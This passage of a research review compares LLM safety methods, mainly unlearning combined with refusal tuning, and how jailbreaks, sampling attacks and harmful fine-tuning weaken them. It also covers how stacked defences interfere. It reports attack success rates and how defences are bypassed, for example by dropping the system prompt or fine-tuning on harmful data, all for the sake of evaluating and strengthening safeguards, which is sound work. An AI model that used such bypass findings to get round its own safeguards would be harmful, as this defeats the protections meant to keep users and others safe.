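Unlearning a harmful answer doesn't teach a model what to say instead. Several methods therefore reduce harmful answers while teaching or preserving safe ones. Their developers have mainly tested them against jailbreaks.

Eraser applies gradient ascent to harmful answers and uses a retain loss to protect general ability. Safe Unlearning lowers the probability of harmful answers with a negative-preference loss and trains the model to give safe replies or a fixed refusal.

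Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, propose CKU, which limits gradient ascent in two ways. They first estimate how much each weight matters to ordinary instructions:

$$I(W,x) = \big|\,W \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)\,\big|$$

A weight scores highly if it is large and the loss is sensitive to it. CKU freezes the highest-scoring 80% in the chosen layers and updates the rest with the loss

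$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; \lambda + \mathcal{L}_f)$$

Here 𝓛_f is the average log-probability of the harmful answers, so it is negative. Training lowers it until it reaches −*λ*, after which the loss is 0 and the updates stop, whereas ordinary gradient ascent has no stopping point.

Shi and colleagues applied CKU, whose loss contains no refusal term, to two Llama chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The resulting models therefore had refusal tuning followed by unlearning. Comparing them with the original chat models shows what unlearning adds. The study didn't test unlearning on a model without refusal training, so it can't show what refusal training adds or whether the two methods reinforce each other.

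JPU (jailbreak path unlearning), which Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) introduced in *JPU*, trains on jailbreak prompts that still work. It begins with 200 templates, keeps the prompts that the current model fails to refuse, and creates variations of them. It then estimates which weights carry these prompts towards the opening "Sure", excludes those that matter most for ordinary tasks, and updates the selected weights to reduce

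$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in B_t}\big[\mathcal{L}_h(x)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_s(H_{\mathrm{curr}},H_{\mathrm{safe}})\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\mathcal{L}_u(x)\big]$$

*B*ₜ is the current batch of jailbreak prompts. 𝓛_h trains the model to refuse them, 𝓛_s moves its activations towards a reference point for safe behaviour, and 𝓛_u preserves performance on the retain set *D*_r. Despite the method's name, no term lowers the probability of particular harmful answers, so JPU is closer to a combination of refusal tuning and representation engineering, applied to a selected set of weights.

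### How much the combined objectives add

The table compares attack success rates, in per cent, from Wang and colleagues' experiments. AutoDAN searches automatically for fluent jailbreak prompts. The mixed test contains 70,000 prompts from six kinds of attack.

| Model | AutoDAN, Llama 2 | AutoDAN, Llama 3 | Mixed, Llama 2 | Mixed, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 27.1 | 24.5 | 21.2 | 16.4 |
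| Eraser | 17.3 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 15.9 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.7 | 10.8 | 13.5 | 15.7 |
| Circuit breaking | 13.2 | 11.5 | 11.2 | 14.8 |
| CKU | 12.7 | 9.8 | 8.2 | 14.1 |
| JPU | 11.6 | 11.2 | 4.4 | 12.2 |

JPU did best in three of the four columns, but its lead is clear only in the mixed test on Llama 2. That test takes its harmful requests from the same set of 50 as JPU's training prompts. CKU and Safe Unlearning both did better than JPU against AutoDAN on Llama 3, which the table reports for a different set of requests.

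The AutoDAN figures for the earlier methods are identical to those Shi and colleagues had already published, so the two papers are not independent evidence for them. Both papers also count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which favours methods that train the model to produce such phrases.

Another attack varies how the model samples its words. When CKU's version of Llama 2 had a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), the attack succeeded 7% of the time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the system prompt out, and without it the attack succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model. Safe Unlearning and Eraser did slightly worse, at 73% and 79%. Wang and colleagues report 1% for JPU, but their figures for the other methods match those measured with a system prompt.

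Ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method at a time, suggest that much of the gain comes from the choice of weights and data. When Shi and colleagues chose CKU's frozen weights at random, the success rate of a GCG attack rose from 1.2% to 2.2% and average accuracy fell from 57.9% to 57.4%. When JPU updated only the first 11 layers, three attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time on average, compared with 6.5% for the recommended layers. Choosing the same number of weights at random removed most of the protection.

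JPU also did consistently better when it kept searching for new jailbreaks than when it used a fixed set. Wang and colleagues report that each part of the method helped either safety or general ability, including the term that moves activations towards safe behaviour. But they did not give ordinary refusal tuning the same supply of new jailbreaks, so it is hard to tell how much of JPU's lead comes from combining objectives and how much from better training data.

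JPU avoided the usual increase in over-refusal. On XSTest, mistaken refusals fell from 28.8% to 22.4% for Llama 2 and from 3.2% to 1.6% for Llama 3. This makes the joint objective promising for a hosted model. The main experiments for CKU and JPU didn't change the weights after training, so they don't show whether either method resists relearning.

### When the attacker keeps training

Most of the resistance described so far was measured against attacks of a fixed length, but someone who has the weights can train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested six of them on four chat models. They fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates, and measured harmfulness and general ability during training.

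One of the six combines NPO with sharpness-aware training, which tries to keep a safeguard working when the weights change slightly. Zloczower and colleagues describe it as one of a family of defences that minimise

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

The first term measures the worst failure of the safeguard and general ability that any change *δ* within a permitted set Δ can cause. The second protects the general ability of the unchanged model. The approach resembles latent adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights. It offers no protection once further training moves the weights outside Δ.

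In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended version's 0.528.

Some attacks also damaged the model. Qwen3 8B was defended with VAA, which also trains against changes to the weights. After the attack, its harmfulness was 0.241, but its general ability had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255. VAA kept Zephyr's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the defended Zephyr's general ability was only 0.425 before any attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model.

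Rosati and colleagues' retraining tests measure more directly what sharpness-aware training adds to NPO. At the highest learning rate, the model trained with both methods took 63 steps to relearn the biology answers, compared with 46 for NPO alone. At the middle rate, both models took 46. At the lowest, neither passed 60% within 510 steps, and the model trained with both methods ended about five points lower. With only three runs per setting, these differences are too small to establish much more than a short delay.

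Circuit breaking lasted 23 steps at the highest rate, and O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model lasted 126, longer than any of the unlearned models. The filtered model has a different architecture and training history, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with their finding that filtering resists retraining best.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, used a single harmful dataset, and did not test Layered Unlearning, SpecDef, CKU or JPU. Longer training is a serious concern for Layered Unlearning, because a barrier between parts of the forget set might weaken as the weights move further. Longer training matters less for SpecDef at a high *α*, where ordinary fine-tuning can break the model within ten steps. An attacker would have to alter the model's structure before fine-tuning it, and Rosati and colleagues have shown that this works.

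## When one defence weakens another: interference and order

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can still weaken its safeguards. Most safety methods are a kind of fine-tuning, so adding a second one can weaken the first. A developer might teach a model to refuse harmful requests and later have to make it forget someone's personal data. *Defenses at Odds* is the most direct study of how the later step affects the earlier one.

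### Measuring what a second defence undoes

The study covers three risks, with two defences for each. DPO and CAT target safety, NPO and RMU target privacy by unlearning, and Unbias and task-vector editing target fairness. Unbias unlearns stereotypes, while task-vector editing trains a copy of the model to be more biased and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. The team combined each defence with every defence against a different risk, in both orders, giving 24 ordered pairs. They tested each pair on six chat models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for 144 runs.

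The team first trained every model on TOFU's facts about fictitious authors, so the unlearning methods had known facts to remove. The privacy score measures how much of the end of each answer the model can still predict. The safety score is the attack success rate on 404 harmful requests, as scored by an automated judge. The team kept only requests that at least one undefended model had answered harmfully, so the attack success rates start high, between 0.57 and 0.70. The requests are fixed, so these rates don't measure how well a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

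Let *M*₀ be the model before either defence, *M*₁ the model after the first and *M*₂ the model after both. If *S*₁ is the score for the risk that the first defence targets, the relative regression rate is

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{S_1(M_2)-S_1(M_1)}{S_1(M_0)-S_1(M_1)}$$

The rate is the risk that the second defence brought back, divided by the risk that the first defence had removed. A rate of 0 means the second defence left the earlier gain intact, and a rate of 1 means it removed all of it. A negative rate means the second defence reduced the earlier risk further.

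On Llama 3.2 1B, DPO lowered the safety score from 0.6535 to 0.4670, where a lower score means less risk. Unlearning with NPO then raised it to 0.5095, reversing nearly a quarter of the improvement. NPO also cut the privacy score from 0.7012 to 0.0562. The team calls this a defence conflict because the second defence reduced the risk it targeted but raised the risk that the first had reduced.

Conflicts occurred in 57 of the 144 runs: 30 of the 48 that began with a fairness defence, 18 of those that began with safety and 9 of those that began with privacy. CAT caused the most consistent conflict, weakening the earlier fairness defence in all 12 runs and undoing between 19% and 72% of its gain. The effects of other pairs varied by model. Applying NPO after DPO undid 70% of the safety gain on Gemma 2 2B, but on Gemma 7B it cut the safety score from 0.2673 to 0.1444.

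### Unlearning before or after safety training

The runs most relevant to combining refusal tuning with capability removal are those that pair safety training with unlearning, 24 in each order. Unlearning after safety training weakened safety in 9 runs, by up to 0.697 of the gain from safety training. Safety training after unlearning weakened forgetting in 8 runs, but by at most 0.053 of the gain from unlearning. These results seem to favour unlearning first.

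However, the two sets of rates concern different risks. DPO's safety gains were fairly small, between 0.12 and 0.39, whereas unlearning usually lowered the privacy score by more than 0.5, so the same rise in score produces a much higher rate when the earlier defence was DPO. In absolute terms, the largest loss of safety was 0.114 and the largest loss of forgetting was 0.036, a ratio of about three to one instead of thirteen to one. DPO's training pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, in which Kumar and colleagues judged most of the preferred replies unsafe. If those replies were not filtered out before training, they may explain why DPO gained so little.

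The rate also doesn't show how the model scores after both steps. The table gives these scores for DPO and NPO, and lower is better for all of them.

| Model | Safety, DPO first | Safety, NPO first | Privacy, DPO first | Privacy, NPO first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.510 | 0.259 | 0.056 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.409 | 0.672 | 0.033 | 0.253 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.519 | 0.608 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
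| Gemma 7B | 0.144 | 0.384 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.388 | 0.474 | 0.077 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.545 | 0.437 | 0.815 | 0.031 |

The rate can be misleading, as it was for Gemma 2 2B. DPO followed by NPO had a rate of 0.697, the worst of any run that combined safety with unlearning, but it produced a safer model than the reverse order, which had a perfect 0. When NPO came first, it raised the safety score, where higher is worse, from 0.569 to 0.808. DPO then lowered it only to 0.608, still worse than before either defence. The rate doesn't include this damage because it measures only the risk that the first defence was meant to reduce.

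Neither order is reliably better, even though the regression rates alone point strongly towards unlearning first. Across all 24 matched pairs, safety training first gave the lower final safety score in 14 and unlearning first did so in 9, with one tie. For privacy, safety training first was better in 11 pairs and unlearning first in 12, with one tie.

An earlier defence can also stop a later one from working. On Qwen2.5 7B, NPO lowered the privacy score from 0.837 to 0.031 when applied first, but only from 0.817 to 0.815 when applied after DPO. RMU after DPO lowered it only to 0.805. The team's conflict count excludes these failures because safety did not get worse. The NPO and RMU runs both started from the same DPO-trained model, so a quirk of that model could be responsible. On Llama 3 8B, DPO cut the safety score by 0.176 when used alone, but by only 0.017 after NPO.

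The team trained each combination only once and warns that the counts don't estimate how often the conflicts would recur. Small rates, such as the 0.0004 by which DPO weakened NPO on Qwen2.5 7B, could easily change sign with another random seed.

The use of TOFU is a further limitation. CAT has no unlearning objective, yet CAT alone more than halved the privacy score on every model, for instance from 0.984 to 0.148 on Gemma 2 2B. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that hazardous knowledge from pretraining would be harder to remove than TOFU's recently learned facts about fictitious authors. Those facts are also unrelated to the harmful requests in the safety test. If a developer unlearned virology from a model that also had to refuse virology questions, the two defences would act on the same text and might interfere much more.

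### Opposing changes in the activations

The team suspected that a later defence weakens an earlier one by moving activations back towards where they were before the earlier one was applied. They tested this on 11 of the 144 runs, chosen to include cases where the earlier protection weakened, held or improved.

For each risk, the researchers found a direction in the undefended model's activations by contrasting two sets of texts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They checked that moving activations along this direction changed the model's preferences. Then, in the defended model, they restored the activations to their original position along it, one layer at a time. If this made risky text more likely, the defence depended at least partly on its change at that layer. To save computation, they judged safety by comparing the probabilities of compliant and refusing openings instead of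 generating whole replies. The check therefore covers only the opening of a reply, which is the part that ordinary safety training changes most.

Let *a*(*x*) be the distance that the first defence moves the activation for text *x* along this direction, and *b*(*x*) the distance that the second defence moves it. The team summarises the relationship as

$$\mathrm{RDC} = \frac{\sum_{\ell,x} a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x)}{\sum_{\ell,x} a_\ell(x)^2}$$

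The sums run over the test texts and, in ten of the cases, over the layers *ℓ* that support both defences. If the first defence moves an activation by −2 and the second moves it by +1, the result is −2/4, or −0.5, so the second has undone half of the first one's shift. A value of −1 means the second has undone the whole shift, and a positive value means both defences move activations in the same direction.

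The value was negative in all eight cases where the earlier protection weakened and positive in the three where it did not. If sign and outcome were unrelated, eight negative and three positive values would match the outcomes perfectly once in 165 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the team picked the cases and several share a model and a first defence. In one of the three positive cases, DPO after NPO on Gemma 2 2B, the privacy score also stayed at 0.0306, which recurs so often in the Gemma results that it looks like the lowest possible score.

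The sizes of the values match the results less well than their signs do. On Llama 3.2 1B, RMU after DPO had a value of −1.687, meaning it pushed activations well past their original position, yet the model lost only 31% of its safety gain. On Gemma 2 2B, NPO after DPO had a value of only −0.050 but undid 70% of the gain. The Gemma value comes from the only layer that supported both defences. One direction per layer evidently captures only part of what changes, as other researchers found when they removed several refusal directions instead of one. The team therefore presents opposing changes as one possible route to a conflict.

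CAT applied after Unbias on Qwen2.5 7B is an exception, because the two defences shared no layers. CAT still moved activations in the wrong direction at the layers Unbias relied on, and it undid 53% of the fairness gain. A defence can therefore cause damage in layers it doesn't depend on, so putting two defences in different layers doesn't guarantee that they won't interfere.

### Penalising changes that undo earlier protection

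The same measurements suggest a remedy. While training the second defence, a developer can penalise any movement that reverses the first one's shift. The team calls this conflict-triggered directional retention (CTDR) and adds a penalty to the second defence's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{2} + \lambda\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\frac{\sum_x \big[\max(0,\,-a_\ell(x)\,b_\ell(x))\big]^2}{\sum_x a_\ell(x)^2+\epsilon}$$

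The weight *w*_ℓ is larger for layers that the first defence depends on more, and *ε* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the first defence moved an activation by −2, a new movement of +1 gives a product of −2 and a penalty of 4/4, or 1, before weighting. A movement of −1 gives a product of +2 and no penalty. The second defence can therefore strengthen the earlier shift, or move the activations in any other direction that does not oppose it, without penalty.

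The team tried CTDR on six of the conflicts. The last column shows how much of the second defence's own gain survived.

| Model | Defences in order | Regression rate without CTDR | With CTDR | Second gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, RMU | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DPO, NPO | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, NPO | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, NPO | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
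| Qwen2.5 7B | NPO, CAT | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unbias, CAT | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

In every case the conflict disappeared with little or no weakening of the second defence. For DPO followed by NPO on Llama 3.2 1B, the new rate implies a final safety score of about 0.39, compared with 0.51 without the penalty. This supports the team's explanation better than the matching signs do, because here the team changed how the activations moved and the regression went away.

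Even so, the team designed the penalty after studying these same cases, and the texts that guide it come from the same collections as the tests. They compare CTDR only with unprotected training, not with the simpler option of mixing some refusal examples into the second round, which might work as well. Any restriction on the updates might provide part of the benefit, as with the random mask in Li, Li and colleagues' unlearning experiment. The method also requires the developer to keep the model from before the first defence, or at least a record of its activations. Nobody has yet shown that the preserved protection survives jailbreaks or further fine-tuning.

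### Side effects of a single defence

A defence can affect other risks even when the model has no earlier defence. In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) used the CrossRiskEval framework to compare 14 defended models with the models they came from. The defended models cover 12 defence strategies, each applied alone. Five members of the team also worked on *Defenses at Odds*, so the two studies are not fully independent.

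The researchers measured nine risks in five trials each and reported the relative change in each score. They call it a conflict when a defence significantly increases a risk it did not target, and a synergy when it significantly decreases one. After RMU, Zephyr 7B complied with 37% fewer direct requests for private information. But when given templates for completing people's email addresses, it gave the right address 27% more often than the original model. A test that used only direct requests would have missed this increase. Safe Unlearning raised the same kind of leakage by 52% in a Mistral model.

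Unlearning for privacy, in turn, affected refusals. Of four unlearned versions of a Llama 2 chat model, three refused harmless requests significantly more often. Refusals rose by 42% for the version trained to say "I don't know", 66% for the one trained to keep its predictions on retained data unchanged, and 100% for gradient difference. These three also complied with harmful requests slightly more often, by 2% to 8%. All four fairness defences increased both mistaken refusals and harmful compliance, and editing the weights of Llama 2 7B to reduce gender stereotypes raised harmful compliance by 72% and mistaken refusals by 20%. When both rise, the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

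These percentages are hard to interpret because they are relative changes and the tables of results do not give the starting rates. A 100% rise could be from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. Exactly 100.0% appears four times, so it may be a ceiling. The significance tests cover variation between repeated trials on the same model, and many of those trials used settings that make the output nearly deterministic. Very small differences can therefore be statistically significant, as a 0.95% rise in one bias measure was. The team also used models released by other developers, so some differences may come from incidental features of how those models were trained.

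Meng and colleagues trace the side effects to individual neurons. They score each neuron by how much the probability of a risky answer changes as the neuron's value goes from 0 to its usual level. A "conflict-entangled" neuron raises one risk and lowers another, so a defence that turns it down to reduce the first risk will increase the second. In a Mistral model, about 458 neurons mattered for fairness, of which 26 had the opposite effect on privacy and 19 on safety. For four of the five safety defences, most of the conflict-entangled neurons had moved in the direction that matched the measured changes in both privacy and fairness. A majority of so few neurons is weak evidence that they cause the side effects, and the team did not train a defence that leaves them alone to see whether the side effects stop.

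### Refusals on different topics depend on one another

Developers sometimes want a model to stop refusing on one topic. A medical chatbot, for example, has to answer questions that a general assistant might decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to do this through unlearning. They collected a model's own refusals on one topic and used NPO to make them less likely, without training on any harmful answers. They then measured refusals on seven topics. The table shows the percentage of test prompts refused for four of them.

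| Model | Refusals unlearned | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 93.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Cybersecurity | 10.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | 13.0 | 18.3 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

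Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had a fairly contained effect, though it also lowered Mistral's safety refusals by 30 points. Unlearning safety refusals had much wider effects. In both Mistral and Qwen, it left refusals on cybersecurity, which the team had not targeted, lower than refusals on safety. MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point on Mistral and less on Qwen, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the drop in refusals. The MMLU losses were small partly because the team stopped training before general ability dropped much.

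The team then repeated the safety experiment with a retain set containing ordinary instructions and refusals on the other topics. Cybersecurity refusals recovered fully on Mistral, to 69.5%, but only to 55% on Qwen. Bias refusals recovered to 56.5% on Mistral and 70% on Qwen, both far below their original rates. Retain data therefore helps, but including a topic in the retain set did not always fully restore refusals on that topic.

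Mushtaq and colleagues looked for an explanation in the original models' activations. At an early layer, the cybersecurity direction in Mistral resembled the activations for safety prompts more than those for other topics, while the safety direction resembled the activations for every other topic. These similarities match the pattern of damage and fit Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction controls refusal across many kinds of request. If the relationship between similarity and damage holds more widely, developers could use it to predict which refusals to protect, although the team examined only two target topics and one layer.

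The team meant to reduce refusals in this experiment, so it doesn't show that unlearning hazardous facts will also reduce them. But this could happen by accident if a developer builds a forget set from conversations about a hazardous topic and some of them contain refusals. Unlearning would then suppress the refusals along with the facts.

Removing hazardous facts could also weaken refusal, even if the forget set contains no refusals. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may need some hazardous knowledge to recognise a hazard, though they offer no experiment. For example, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities might fail to notice them in new code. The nearest evidence is from O'Brien and colleagues, who found that filtering made a small chat model more vulnerable to few-shot prompts, but their filter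 targeted toxic text rather than a body of facts. A direct test would be to unlearn a hazardous subject from a refusal-tuned model and count its refusals on that subject before and after.

Barez and colleagues also warn that combining several safety methods can compound the loss of general ability, since each begins with a model that the last one has degraded. The losses in *Defenses at Odds* were modest, with every combination of safety training and unlearning staying within 2.8 points of the undefended model on MMLU. The study lists no MMLU scores for the individual defences, so it can't show whether two defences together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Longer sequences, such as a new unlearning request every month, could reduce general ability considerably more.

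### Editing, compression and the order of steps

Developers also change models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as correcting individual facts (knowledge editing) or reducing the memory or computation a model needs (compression). In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of unlearning, knowledge editing and compression, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They compressed models by pruning, which sets some weights to zero, and by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. For unlearning, they applied gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU to WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. None of the combinations included refusal tuning.

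They compare the two orders of each pair with two measures. If *κ*_AB is the success of one method, from 0 to 1, when A comes before B, and *κ*_BA is its success in the reverse order, then

$$\text{order-free error} = 1-\max(\kappa_{AB},\,\kappa_{BA}), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_{AB}-\kappa_{BA}|$$

Order-free error measures how far the better order falls short of full success, and order sensitivity measures how much the order matters. The paper's equation for order-free error has a minimum where the text has a maximum, but only the maximum fits the results. Combining gradient ascent with LoRA editing gave an order sensitivity of 1.0, so the edits must have succeeded completely in one order and failed completely in the other. The order-free error was 0.00, whereas a minimum would have made it 1.

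RMU was much less sensitive to order than the other methods. With each of three editing methods, at least 97% of edits succeeded in the better order, and the other order changed this by at most one percentage point. With gradient difference, the better order was about as good, but only 32% to 53% of edits succeeded in the worse one. Forgetting was also stable with RMU, since WMDP accuracy varied by no more than four points between orders. The edited facts came from general question-answering data and had little in common with the hazardous material, which probably reduced interference between editing and unlearning.

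RMU's advantage carries over only partly to safety training. When the same measure is applied to the scores in *Defenses at Odds*, the order of DPO and RMU changed the final safety score by an average of 0.04 across the six models, compared with 0.17 for DPO and NPO. With CAT instead of DPO, order mattered slightly more for RMU (0.07) than for NPO (0.05). With DPO, order also affected forgetting about equally for the two unlearning methods, by 0.19 for RMU and 0.18 for NPO, mostly because both failed on Qwen2.5 7B when applied after DPO. If order matters little when a method is combined with factual edits, a developer can't assume the same will be true with safety training.

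With compression, the order has a clearer effect. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that unlearning is generally harder after compression, and they recommend unlearning first. Pruning before RMU could leave much more of the hazardous knowledge in place, especially when it removed a large share of the weights. At moderate levels of compression, the effect depended on the technique. When pruning removed a quarter of the weights, the order changed RMU's WMDP score by only two or three points. With 4-bit quantisation, the order changed the score by one point using AWQ but by 18 using GPTQ. Gradient difference mostly followed the same rule, though it sometimes worked better on an already quantised model. Gradient ascent showed the opposite trend, but it unlearned so poorly that this is weak evidence.

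Most compressed models can't be trained directly, so to test compressing first, the team restored the compressed model to its full format, applied unlearning and then compressed it again. The second compression may undo some of the unlearning, which would make this order look worse than the difficulty of unlearning alone would make it. The team suggests that compression changes how a model encodes knowledge, but did not examine the mechanism. The general pattern also held on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B, and when the team combined all three kinds of change.

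MMLU scores again did little to reveal the interference. Pairs of methods with almost identical scores differed widely in whether the edits lasted. Reversing the order in which the team applied MEMIT, an editing method, and Wanda, a pruning method, left MMLU unchanged but altered the success of the edits by 24 points. To find such interference, a developer has to repeat the original test for each earlier change after every later change, including compression, and run it on the version that people will use.
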